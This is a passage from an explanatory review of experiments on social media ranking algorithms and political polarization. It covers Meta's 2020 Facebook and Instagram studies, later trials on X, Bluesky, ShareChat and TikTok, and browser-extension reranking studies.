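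Meta also limited what the experiments could test. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) says the company could reject a design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons. But Wagner says some academics wanted to invent new features that might reduce polarization, and Meta wasn't willing. All four experiments therefore removed or reduced something, and none tested a feed designed to be less divisive. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says the academics had full operational and intellectual independence. Wagner calls it "independence by permission". He trusts the results but doesn't think other projects should copy the arrangement.

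### What the chronological feed changed

Andrew Guess of Princeton led *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, a study of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. From September 24 to December 23, a random group on each platform saw the newest posts first, while the control group kept the usual ranked feed.

People with the chronological feed used the platforms much less. On Facebook, the control group spent 73 percent more time a day than the average monthly US user, and the chronological group spent 37 percent more, according to the Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. So the chronological feed cut time on Facebook by about a fifth (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). Iyer's primer misreads the control group's figure and gives the drop as 73 percent. Some of the time went to other apps. Iyer reports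 increases of 36 percent on TikTok (2.2 hours over the whole study) and 20 percent on YouTube (5.6 hours).

On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half. The share from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 percent and the share from opposing sources fell from 20.7 to 18.7 percent, while the share from sources in the middle rose.

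One possible explanation for the increase in misinformation and the decrease in incivility is that the ranking algorithm was promoting insults, which get reactions, and demoting material that Meta's models class as problematic. A chronological feed does neither, so users see fewer posts picked for the reactions they provoke but lose some protection from unreliable sources. This is only an inference, because the experiment didn't test promotion and demotion separately.

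The content figures are shares of the feed, and the chronological group spent less time reading theirs. If the number of posts they saw fell in proportion to their time on Facebook, they still saw about a third more posts from untrustworthy sources in total (1.67 × 0.79 = 1.32), but about 60 percent fewer uncivil ones.

In the surveys, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, issue polarization, knowledge of the election or the news, or turnout. This result is hard to interpret because so much changed at once. Less incivility could have made people warmer towards the other party while more misinformation made them cooler, and the two effects could have roughly cancelled out. People with the chronological feed also kept seeing posts from friends who still had the ranked one, so the algorithm may still have influenced them indirectly.

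### Removing one kind of content

The other three experiments kept the ranked feed and changed one ingredient.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), the other experiment that Guess led, found that posts users pass on to their own contacts make up more than a quarter of what Facebook users see. For three months, Meta removed all of these reshared posts from the feeds of a random group within a sample of about 23,000 people. This group saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on partisan news less often. They spent only about 5 percent less time on Facebook and did not detectably move to other platforms.

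Removing reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds did not significantly change their political attitudes, but they knew less about the news. The drop in knowledge was clear among the participants and less certain once the researchers weighted the results to represent all users. Guess attributes it to reshares carrying more trustworthy than untrustworthy news, so that people learn from them on balance. Leaving Facebook involved a similar trade-off.

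*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, an experiment led by Brendan Nyhan of Dartmouth College, tested the idea of the echo chamber, in which people hear mostly from their own side. Facebook's software estimated the political leaning of each user and of the friends, Pages and groups in their feed. For the treatment group, Meta pushed down all posts from sources that shared the user's leaning, even those about pets or dinner, because they too can remind people which side they are on. Meta pushed these posts down as far as it could without leaving some feeds nearly empty.

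The average user in the treatment group saw 92 posts a day from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the control group. Like-minded sources' share of the feed fell from 53.7 to 36.2 percent, while the share from sources on the other side rose by 7 percentage points and the share from sources in the middle rose by 10. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of what people saw, and posts from sources that repeatedly shared misinformation fell from 0.76 to 0.55 percent. Time on Facebook did not change significantly.

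People partly resisted the change. They were more likely than the control group to comment on or reshare the like-minded posts they did see, and less likely to engage with the posts they saw from the other side.

Seeing fewer like-minded posts did not significantly change any of the eight main measures of attitudes, which included affective polarization, extreme views and belief in false claims that suited the person's party. Seven of the estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth was in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction, since people who saw fewer like-minded posts judged the candidates slightly more along party lines (0.056 SD). The team also made 272 comparisons between subgroups, such as people with more and less extreme views, and none was significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

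Participants in this treatment lost 51 like-minded posts a day, but only three or four of those were political if politics made up about 7 percent of them, as it did in the median Facebook user's feed.

Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment on political ads with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. In the control groups, the average Facebook user saw 23 political ads a week and the average Instagram user saw 6. Meta replaced all political ads with other ads for one randomly chosen group on each platform. For another group on Facebook, it removed only the political ads that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as lists of supporters. The team had planned to continue into December, but the experiment lasted six weeks because Meta unexpectedly stopped running political ads after election day.

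Removing the ads had no significant effect on any of nine main outcomes once the team adjusted for multiple tests. Campaigns mostly showed the ads to their own supporters, and 46 percent of the presidential ads asked for donations while only 26 percent tried to persuade, which helps explain the result. This experiment is also the least informative about engagement optimization, because Facebook adds ads after the ranking step.

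### Effects too small to see

The table sets the changes in exposure beside the changes in attitudes.

| Change to the feed | Sample and length | What people saw | Time on the platform | Attitudes and knowledge | Effects excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram; three months | On Facebook, untrustworthy sources up by more than two thirds, uncivil posts down by almost half | Down about 21% on Facebook | No significant change | Beyond about ±0.03 SD at best |
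| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook; three months | Reshares down from over a quarter of posts to none | Down about 5% | Lower news knowledge among participants; no significant change in polarization | Beyond about ±0.03 SD at best |
| Fewer like-minded posts | 23,377 on Facebook; three months | Like-minded share down from 53.7% to 36.2% | No significant change | No significant change | Beyond ±0.12 SD on all eight main measures |
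| No political ads | 36,906 on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram; six weeks | Political ads down from 23 a week to none on Facebook, and from 6 to none on Instagram | Possibly up slightly on Facebook | No significant change | Above 0.043 SD for polarization, knowledge, participation and trust in the election |

The ±0.03 SD margin for the two experiments that Guess led is a rough estimate from their sample sizes, assuming two equal groups. Weighting the answers to represent all users makes the real margins wider.

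These ranges rule out large month-to-month increases in polarization from any one of these features, but they don't rule out small effects. At the average rate affective polarization has grown in the US, an increase of 0.043 SD takes about two years and one of 0.12 SD takes nearly six. The like-minded experiment could detect smaller effects on affective polarization than the ±0.12 SD suggests, with a minimum detectable effect of 0.019 SD in its sample.

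How strongly the results count against the theory depends on how much each experiment changed the relevant exposure. Suppose cutting like-minded posts by 1 SD would make people 0.2 SD less polarized. The experiment cut them by 0.77 SD, so polarization should have fallen by about 0.15 SD, which the results rule out. If people respond just as strongly to incivility, the expected change is only 0.03 SD, because exposure to uncivil posts fell by just 0.15 SD. The experiment couldn't rule out a change that small for most of the eight outcomes. It is therefore strong evidence against the echo-chamber theory, at least over three months, but much weaker evidence about uncivil posts.

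Changing the feed may only have been able to produce small effects. Even leaving Facebook lowered affective polarization by an estimated 0.03 SD, and changing part of the feed would presumably do less. None of the four feed experiments could have detected an effect of 0.01 SD.

Small effects can still matter. The results of the ad experiment are compatible with up to 30 net votes per $1,000 of ads, while Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate of about 6 for television. At the top of the range, donations alone would have more than paid for the ads. The team also reports excluding turnout effects above "0.0069 percentage points", but it scored turnout as 0 or 1, so the limit is almost certainly 0.69 percentage points, which would be enough to decide a close state.

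Timing may also have hidden some effects. Most people had made up their minds by fall 2020, and Wagner thinks an election is probably the worst time to look for a drop in polarization. The participants had also used these platforms for years, and switching off a ranking algorithm can't show whether it had already shaped their views. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues later tried to address this question on X, as Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* describes. Nyhan's team chose for ethical reasons to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it, though an increase might have had a larger effect.

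Meta's public interpretation of the results was more favorable to the company. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that they added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization, according to Tech Policy Press. *Science*, which published three of the first four papers, objected to Clegg's interpretation. Wagner agreed with the journal and told Hendrix that nobody serious had claimed social media was the only cause. Wagner also reported that Meta's researchers had expected these experiments to show the smallest effects of the 17 planned papers and had recommended finishing them first. That order suited Meta, but the academics agreed to it, and these experiments were also the quickest to analyze.

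### The emergency measures

A more serious problem, which came to light later, is that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, and the chronological-feed paper did not report them. The changes were meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) argues that they altered the feed the control group saw during the experiment.

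Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of how often users viewed links to more than a thousand news outlets. From election day until early March 2021, the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24 percent lower than before. The experiment ran until December 23, so for more than half of it, the comparison group's feed had unusually strict controls on misinformation. Readers could easily conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation, when some of the protection was temporary.

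Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues recognize this caveat but don't think it answers the objection, because the ranking changed during the experiment.

In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, a ranked feed of the same length therefore had about 59. If the emergency measures had removed 24 percent of the untrustworthy posts that the ranked feed would otherwise have shown, it would have had 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78, without them. That is still less than in the chronological feed, but by roughly 22 percent instead of 41.

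The true correction could be smaller or larger. The 24 percent drop began on election day, almost six weeks into the experiment, so applying it to all three months overcorrects. But Meta had probably begun its measures earlier. Iyer describes a companion study in which views of widely shared misinformation fell to almost zero in the two weeks before the election, as Meta was introducing them. Bagchi and colleagues also defined untrustworthy sources differently, and they compared periods instead of randomly chosen groups, so the drop may reflect people reading different news once the voting was over.

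The objection therefore seriously weakens the conclusion about exposure. The chronological feed probably contained more untrustworthy content than Facebook's normal feed would have, but the difference was perhaps only half as large as the paper implied. The objection less clearly affects the finding that incivility fell, because Bagchi and colleagues didn't measure incivility.

The conclusion about attitudes holds up better. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair, although the comparison is with the feed as Meta ran it that fall. The like-minded experiment gives a hint that the results would have been similar with the normal algorithm. It happened to cut the share of posts from repeat sources of misinformation by 28 percent, slightly more than the drop that Bagchi and colleagues found. That cut came to less than one post a day, and attitudes did not change. A similar increase in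 the control group's feed probably wouldn't have changed them much either. But the like-minded experiment ran in the same months, when the emergency measures applied to both of its groups, so nobody in it saw Facebook's normal election-season feed.

The emergency measures also expose a weakness in the partnership that the academics could not fix by controlling the analysis. The academics had registered their plans in advance, but Meta didn't have to register changes to its algorithm, and the public still doesn't know when most of the 63 measures took effect or what each one did. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its feed because it knows researchers are watching. They don't show that Meta did this, and fears about voter-fraud claims are enough to explain the measures. Meta later withdrew them, and some employees said it did so for the sake of growth. When Bagchi and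 colleagues published their critique in September 2024, shortly before the next presidential election, Meta had not updated the dataset behind it since 2022.

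## Switching the ranking algorithm on or off on X, Bluesky, TikTok and ShareChat

Meta's 2020 chronological-feed experiment tested the effect of taking a ranked feed away from people who already used one. A 2023 experiment on X also tested the effect of giving a ranked feed to people who didn't use one, and they became slightly more conservative in some opinions. Other teams have replaced the ranked feeds on Bluesky, TikTok and the Indian platform ShareChat. Each team used a different replacement, so their results are hard to compare directly.

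### Seven weeks on X

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment they ran without X's cooperation. Through the survey company YouGov, they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 people finished the study. At the start, 76 percent used the ranked "For you" feed, which is X's default, and 24 percent used the chronological "Following" feed. They randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them $2.50 for using it and returning for the final survey.

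About half the people in each starting group switched feeds and half stayed, so the study is effectively two experiments. Comparing those who switched with those who stayed among people who started on the chronological feed gives the effect of switching the ranking algorithm on. The same comparison among people who started on the ranked feed gives the effect of switching it off. About 85 percent of participants said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

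The table shows intention-to-treat effects in SD, with 95 percent confidence intervals where the paper's text gives them.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
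| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 |
| All policy and news opinions combined (higher means more conservative) | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lower wellbeing | 0.03 | 0.01 |

None of the effects of switching the algorithm off was statistically significant. For switching it on, the p-value was 0.004 on the combined opinion index, which reduces the risk of picking out a chance result from many questions.

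People changed some of their views without becoming more partisan or colder towards the other party. The estimates for partisanship and affective polarization are precise enough to exclude changes of more than about 0.04 SD. Switching the algorithm off didn't measurably improve wellbeing either, and the published figures exclude a gain of more than about 0.03 SD, half the gain from leaving Facebook in the 2020 deactivation trial. On X, at least, the algorithm doesn't seem to make its regular users much unhappier than a chronological feed would, though seven weeks may be too short to undo any harm.

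A feed setting that can change opinions on a war or a criminal case has real political influence, whichever direction it moves them. A conservative shift isn't a harm in itself, and the experiment didn't find the increased hostility and lower mood that critics of engagement optimization mostly predicted.

### Why switching off might not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues think the effects differ because of the accounts people follow. Suppose a user follows a conservative activist after seeing one of the activist's posts in the ranked feed. The activist's posts will then appear in the chronological feed too, so the user will keep seeing them after switching the ranking off.

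Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in their ranked and chronological feeds. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. Conservative posts made up 14.6 percent of the chronological feed and 17.1 percent of the ranked one, while the share of liberal posts was 32.0 percent and 33.0 percent, respectively. The largest difference was in posts from news organizations, which made up 26.7 percent of the chronological feed but only 11.3 percent of the ranked one.

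Switching the algorithm on also led people to follow a larger number of conservative accounts than people who stayed on the chronological feed (0.17 SD), especially those of conservative activists (0.18 SD), but it didn't increase the number of liberal accounts they followed. These new follows changed their chronological feeds, where the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the other group's (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the trial. People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts as before.

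It's less clear that the new follows caused the change in opinions. The researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to follow an activist, and strangers' posts might have shifted people's views first, leading them to follow conservative accounts. Nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again. The claim that the algorithm's effects last comes from comparing different people, some of whom gained the ranked feed while others lost it. A more direct test would give chronological users the ranked feed for seven weeks, take it away and survey them a few months later.

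The levels of opinion in each group do fit the explanation quite well:

| Opinion at the end of the study | Chronological throughout | Chronological, switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Ranked, switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
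| No positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

After seven weeks with the ranked feed, the former chronological users had opinions much like those of people who had always used the ranked feed. This would fit with the algorithm changing people's opinions by a certain amount fairly quickly, after which they remain stable. But the two groups contain different kinds of people, so the match could be a coincidence.

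In a small sample of 599 people, switching the algorithm off raised the amount of posts they saw from liberal news outlets by 0.50 SD and from conservative ones by 0.28 SD. Opinions still didn't change, which makes it less likely that the loss of news posts explains why opinions shifted among people who switched the algorithm on.

If this account is right, it could explain why Meta's experiment found no political effects. Everyone in that experiment already had a ranked feed, and those who lost it kept the friends, Pages and groups they had gathered while using it. If Gauthier and colleagues had studied only people who started on the ranked feed, they too would have found no detectable effect of X's algorithm on political views. They suggest that deactivation can have political effects even when switching to a chronological feed doesn't, because people who leave a platform also stop seeing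 posts from the accounts they followed. That suggestion is more speculative, since the political effects of deactivation were small or uncertain.

### The people who had chosen the chronological feed

The evidence that switching the algorithm on has an effect comes entirely from 1,206 people, 580 of whom switched. Only 556 of the 1,206 shared data on whom they followed. The confidence interval for the combined opinion index runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD, so the true effect could be a third of the estimate. The group used to test switching the algorithm off was about three times as large, and its results rule out a liberal shift of more than about 0.03 SD.

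Is the difference between the two effects just noise? Probably not. If switching off simply reversed switching on, a mismatch as large as the one in the published estimates would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. (This treats the two groups as independent, which is reasonable because they contain different people.)

A bigger problem is that the 1,206 users had chosen the chronological feed themselves. They were slightly older than the ranked-feed users, more likely to be white and to have a degree, and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on traits like these, and the results hardly changed, but they couldn't adjust for traits they didn't measure. As they point out, someone who turns the ranking off may care more than most about controlling what they see, and may react differently when they lose that control.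 In that case, the 0.12 SD would apply only to an unusual minority of users.

The explanation based on follows implies that exposure to the ranked feed has lasting effects. But because that feed is the default, most of the chronological group had probably already used it, so exposing them to it again should have had less effect. The effect on new users may therefore be larger than 0.12 SD, or the effects of earlier exposure may fade more than the explanation suggests. Randomly assigning new users to one feed or the other from their first day would avoid both this problem and the self-selection.

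The sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably, but the effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. That fits the idea that people are more open to messages they already lean towards.

The experiment also can't establish why X's algorithm favored conservative posts. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes whatever gets the most engagement, and that the most engaging political posts here happened to be conservative. On this view, the same system could push people leftward in another country. Gauthier and colleagues say the effects also depend on the owner's preferences. Their experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the company and about a year before he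 endorsed Trump. But they also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm already favored right-wing content before Musk owned it, which gives Quattrociocchi's explanation some support.

### Three purpose-built feeds on Bluesky

Researchers who study X's ranked feed cannot change its algorithm, but Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles X, lets anyone build a feed for its users. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) built three such feeds for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. They recruited 2,000 active US users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of the feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election.

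The engagement feed took the posts that had drawn the most engagement on Bluesky over the past day and week, then used each person's past behavior to pick the ones they were most likely to respond to. The chronological feed showed recent posts sampled from all of Bluesky, so unlike an ordinary chronological feed, it wasn't limited to accounts the person followed. The third feed, called "diversified extremity", also aimed for engagement, but it ranked political posts lower if they were toxic or came from people who posted more than five times a day, and higher if they were constructive.

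Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement feed contained roughly 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), published by the university's business school in Kellogg Insight, reports a smaller post-election increase of 57.3 percent for political posts alone. The 80 percent figure may apply mainly to moral outrage, or the two articles may have used different calculations.

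This result is less informative than it sounds because the researchers wrote the algorithm. In the peer reviews that *Nature* published with the study by Brady and colleagues, one reviewer said that measuring what each feed contained sounded "almost like a manipulation check", meaning a test of whether the feeds worked as intended. The criticism is partly fair, but the researchers didn't program the engagement feed to favor outrage. They ranked posts by popularity and predicted interest, and the feed still showed more outrage, as critics of engagement optimization predict. The size of the increase is specific to this algorithm, and big platforms add quality filters that could make theirs better or worse.

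Posts from outside a person's network were more often toxic than posts from accounts they followed (15.8 percent versus 10.0 percent at the peak). An ordinary chronological feed, which leaves out posts from strangers, would presumably have reduced toxicity further.

People's beliefs only partly matched what they saw. Compared with the chronological group, people with the engagement feed thought their own political side disliked the other side more, especially after the election. Other results went against the researchers' predictions. The engagement group thought others were less accepting of toxic political posts, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. William Brady, who led the study, suggests that toxic posts attract angry replies, which readers take as a sign of disapproval.

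Before the election, the engagement group's estimate of the share of toxic posts on Bluesky was also 3.75 percentage points lower than the chronological group's, even though the engagement group's feeds contained more of them. About 6 percent of posts were toxic, but both groups guessed far higher, and the chronological group overestimated the share by about 33 points. A few weeks of a different feed may do little to change beliefs that are this inaccurate.

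Attitudes on six political issues, including abortion and gun control, didn't become detectably more extreme. Before the election, the engagement group was 0.46 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, with an interval from −0.84 to 1.77. Northwestern's summary also reports no significant change in how people posted, liked or shared. But the study's supplement lists some differences, including that people with the engagement feed engaged slightly more with posts about social groups, and slightly less with toxic posts, than the chronological group did.

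The trial's final analysis covered 1,475 people across three feeds, probably too few to detect the effects on attitudes that other trials have found. One reviewer of an earlier plan for 1,600 people warned that such effects are usually much smaller than the 0.10 standard deviations the trial could detect. The number of logins didn't differ between the feeds, but participants had to log in twice a day, so the trial can't show whether people would leave a less engaging feed.

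The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Brady told Kellogg Insight that the team made no top-down decision about content and only reduced the influence of extreme users. But the scoring formula in the supplement directly penalizes toxicity, so some of the improvement was built in. The formula also rewarded constructive posts, yet the diversified feed contained slightly fewer of them. One reason is that the most frequent posters write many constructive posts as well as toxic ones, and the formula pushed all their political posts down.

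### Random posts on ShareChat

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports a much larger experiment in India, run with a TikTok-like platform of about 200 million users. The paper calls the platform "TipTop", apparently a pseudonym for ShareChat. Its algorithm ranks posts to maximize the time people spend on the platform. The platform replaced this feed with random posts for 2 million randomly chosen users, while another 6 million kept the usual feed. The users had agreed only to the platform's terms of service and hadn't volunteered for a study, which avoids the selection problem in Meta's 2020 experiments.

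Kalra measured exposure to hateful posts about India's Muslim minority by counting the political posts that an automated classifier scored as toxic. In a month, the average person with the usual feed viewed 247 posts, 19 of them toxic. People shown random posts viewed 27 percent fewer toxic posts, but they also spent 35 percent less time on the platform and viewed 14 percent fewer posts overall. By a rough calculation from these averages, the toxic share of posts viewed fell from 7.7 to 6.5 percent, and about half of the reduction in exposure came from people viewing fewer posts.

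Exposure to toxic posts fell for some users and rose for others, which the averages don't show. Users who had previously viewed the most toxic posts saw 49 percent fewer, down from 38 a month, while those who had previously viewed the fewest saw more, up from 10 to 13. Personalization had been keeping some hateful posts away from people with little interest in them.

People also became either pickier about what they shared or more determined to share it. The number of toxic posts they shared fell by 20 percent, a smaller drop than in the number they viewed, and their chance of sharing a toxic post after seeing it rose by 18 percent. For example, someone who used to see 100 toxic posts and share 10 might now see 73 and share 8 or 9.

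Kalra takes this as evidence that users have fairly fixed tastes and seek out posts the algorithm no longer brings them. The sharing rate could also rise without any extra searching, because people who share only the few posts they like best will share a larger fraction when they see fewer. Under either explanation, sharing falls proportionally less than exposure. In Kalra's model of the platform, a 1 percent cut in exposure to toxic posts lowers the sharing of them by only 0.16 percent, though this figure depends on the model's assumptions as well as the experimental data.

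The most interested users also viewed 23 percent fewer posts on the platform. In a follow-up survey of more than 8,000 people, they reported spending more time on other apps, where they may have seen some of the hateful material they had stopped seeing on the platform.

The same survey found no difference in political attitudes between the groups and could rule out changes as small as 5 percentage points. Switching on X's algorithm had effects of about 5 to 7 points on individual questions, so the survey could have missed effects only slightly smaller than those. The Indian experiment also only removed personalization for people who were used to it. On X, removing the ranked feed had no detectable political effect even though adding it did, so Kalra's null result doesn't show that the algorithm had never influenced anyone.

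### TikTok without personalization

European Union law lets TikTok users turn personalization off, and two small studies asked people to do so. *What TikTok Personalization Reveals About Human-AI Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) reports a two-week field experiment with 612 users in the EU. Turning personalization off reduced problematic use (broadly, use that people struggle to control) but had no measurable effect on mental health or affective polarization.

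The fall in problematic use is the clearest support these experiments offer that ranking encourages overuse. But the null results are weak evidence of no effect. With 612 people in two equal groups, a simple comparison would be accurate only to within about 0.16 SD, so it would usually miss a benefit the size of the one from leaving Facebook. Two weeks is also a short time for better habits to improve someone's mental health.

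*For you vs. for everyone* (2025) followed 88 TikTok users for one week with their usual feed and then one week with a less personalized feed. With the less personalized feed, they opened the app less often, spent less time on it and reported better self-regulation, but enjoyed it less. The researchers measured use from screenshots, which are more reliable than people's memories. But like the detox study by Calvert and colleagues, the study compared participants only with themselves, and monitoring their own use every day could explain some of the drop.

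The loss of enjoyment makes it hard to tell whether people were better off. They may have cut out scrolling they would rather not do, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, or the posts may have become duller, or both. The same explanations could account for the 35 percent drop in time spent on ShareChat.

### What replaced the ranked feed

All of these trials compare a ranked feed with one that lacks some part of the ranking, but they removed different parts.

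| Platform | Usual or engagement feed | What replaced it | Posts by strangers in the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X's own "For you" ranking | Posts from followed accounts, newest first | Mostly gone |
| Bluesky | Engagement ranking built by the researchers | Recent posts sampled from the whole network | Most of the feed |
| ShareChat | Personalized ranking designed to maximize time spent | Random posts | Most of the feed |
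| TikTok | TikTok's personalized ranking | A feed not tailored to the user's interests | Presumably most of the feed |

The X and TikTok trials tested settings that people could choose themselves, so they are the most useful guide to the effects of those choices. In Kalra's ShareChat experiment, a feed of random posts reduced usage, so major platforms are unlikely to offer one. But that experiment is better suited to separating what users want from what an algorithm has learned to show them.

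The ShareChat and TikTok trials also tested personalization more than engagement optimization as a whole. A feed of generally popular videos still favors engaging ones but doesn't tailor them to each user. Kalra describes the random posts as a draw from what an average user would see, so they probably also reflected the platform's usual ranking to some extent. If popular posts cause much of the harm, these trials would not show it.

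Switching to an ordinary chronological feed had opposite effects on political content on Facebook and X. On Facebook in 2020, the chronological feed showed people more political content than the ranked feed did. On X in 2023, it showed them slightly less (46.5 percent of posts, compared with 50.2 percent in the ranked feed). One reason may be that X's ranking favored political posts and Facebook's didn't. People also follow different kinds of accounts on the two platforms, and a chronological feed depends entirely on whom they follow.

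*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a chronological feed in which users see only the prominent accounts they have already retweeted. When every user gets this feed, retweets fall by an average of 1.5 per user, although engagement rises in about a third of the months modeled. People also spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already know. The model can't show what would happen if people had chosen those accounts without an algorithm's help.

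## Reordering, adding and hiding posts in existing feeds

A browser extension can change one kind of post and leave the rest of the feed alone. This makes it easier to tell what sort of content does harm than replacing a whole ranked feed, which changes many things at once. Researchers have used extensions to move hostile partisan posts up or down the feed, add news and conciliatory posts, and hide insults. Some of these changes slightly reduced hostility between parties, but none led to a lasting improvement in mood, and in one trial participants' mental health got worse.

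### How an extension changes a feed

To rerank a feed, the extension sends each batch of posts to the researchers' server for scoring and displays the list it returns. Extensions that only hide posts can simply delete them from the page and close the gap.

All this takes time, and a slow feed could change people's behavior by itself. Stray and colleagues, who ran the largest of these trials, gave their server half a second to respond and imposed the same delay on the control group. To save time, they reordered only the first 50 or so posts. They left ads and posts without text where they were.

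Researchers can add posts they have collected elsewhere, so they aren't limited to those the platform has already selected. They still can't alter the feeds in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling.

### Partisan hostility on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes two parallel experiments on a total of 1,256 X users in the summer before the 2024 presidential election. *Science* published the trial in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

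Both experiments left everyone's feed unchanged for three days, then used the extension to change some feeds for the next seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for about half of them. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts to the feeds of about half. The added posts came from other participants' feeds and fitted the user's own political side. Everyone else kept their normal feed.

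The table shows the effects on 100-point scales, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the trial | 2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | 3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | 5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |
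| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) | 4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |

The two effects on warmth after the trial only just pass the usual significance threshold (p = 0.035 and 0.036). They are more convincing together, because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as predicted. Combining the two tests gives a p-value of about 0.003. Most participants (74 percent) said the extension had not affected their experience of X, so they probably weren't trying to give the answers the researchers wanted.

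The two effects on warmth are about the same size, but the changes in exposure differed. Moving hostile posts down the feed cut exposure to them by 91 percent, while adding more raised it by only 23 percent. If attitudes changed in proportion to exposure, the extra posts should have lowered warmth by about 0.5 points, not 2.5. Perhaps people noticed the added posts more, but the mismatch could also be chance, since the interval for the experiment that added posts includes 0.5.

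The effects on anger and sadness did not show up in the survey after the trial, which asked how often people had felt each emotion while reading social media over the past week. A trial that measures mood only at the end could therefore miss brief distress that people feel whenever they open the app. But anger that people barely remember a few days later may not do much harm. Neither experiment affected how calm or excited people felt.

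Piccardi and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the people they screened because political posts made up less than 5 percent of their feeds, so the results apply to people who see at least some politics. Before the change, hostile posts made up about 11 percent of what participants saw. The effect on a typical X user would presumably be smaller.

### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

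In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects last longer than a week and extend beyond X. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political opponents. They chose three winners, added two algorithms of their own, and randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five or to a control group. A browser extension changed people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit from fall 2024 until early 2025, in most cases for four to five months.

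The team's own two algorithms used classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that also helped fund the study. "Uprank Bridging" scored each post or comment on six qualities, including reasoning, compassion and curiosity, and ranked by the average. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also subtracted points for bad qualities:

score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Divisive rhetoric here includes fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, while toxicity includes insults and threats. Suppose a well-argued but angry post gets 0.5 for bridging, 0.6 for divisive rhetoric and 0.4 for toxicity, and a milder post gets 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The first algorithm puts the angry post on top. The second gives it 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0 and the milder post 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.2, so the milder post moves to the top. Both algorithms moved posts by an average of about 30 percent of the list's length.

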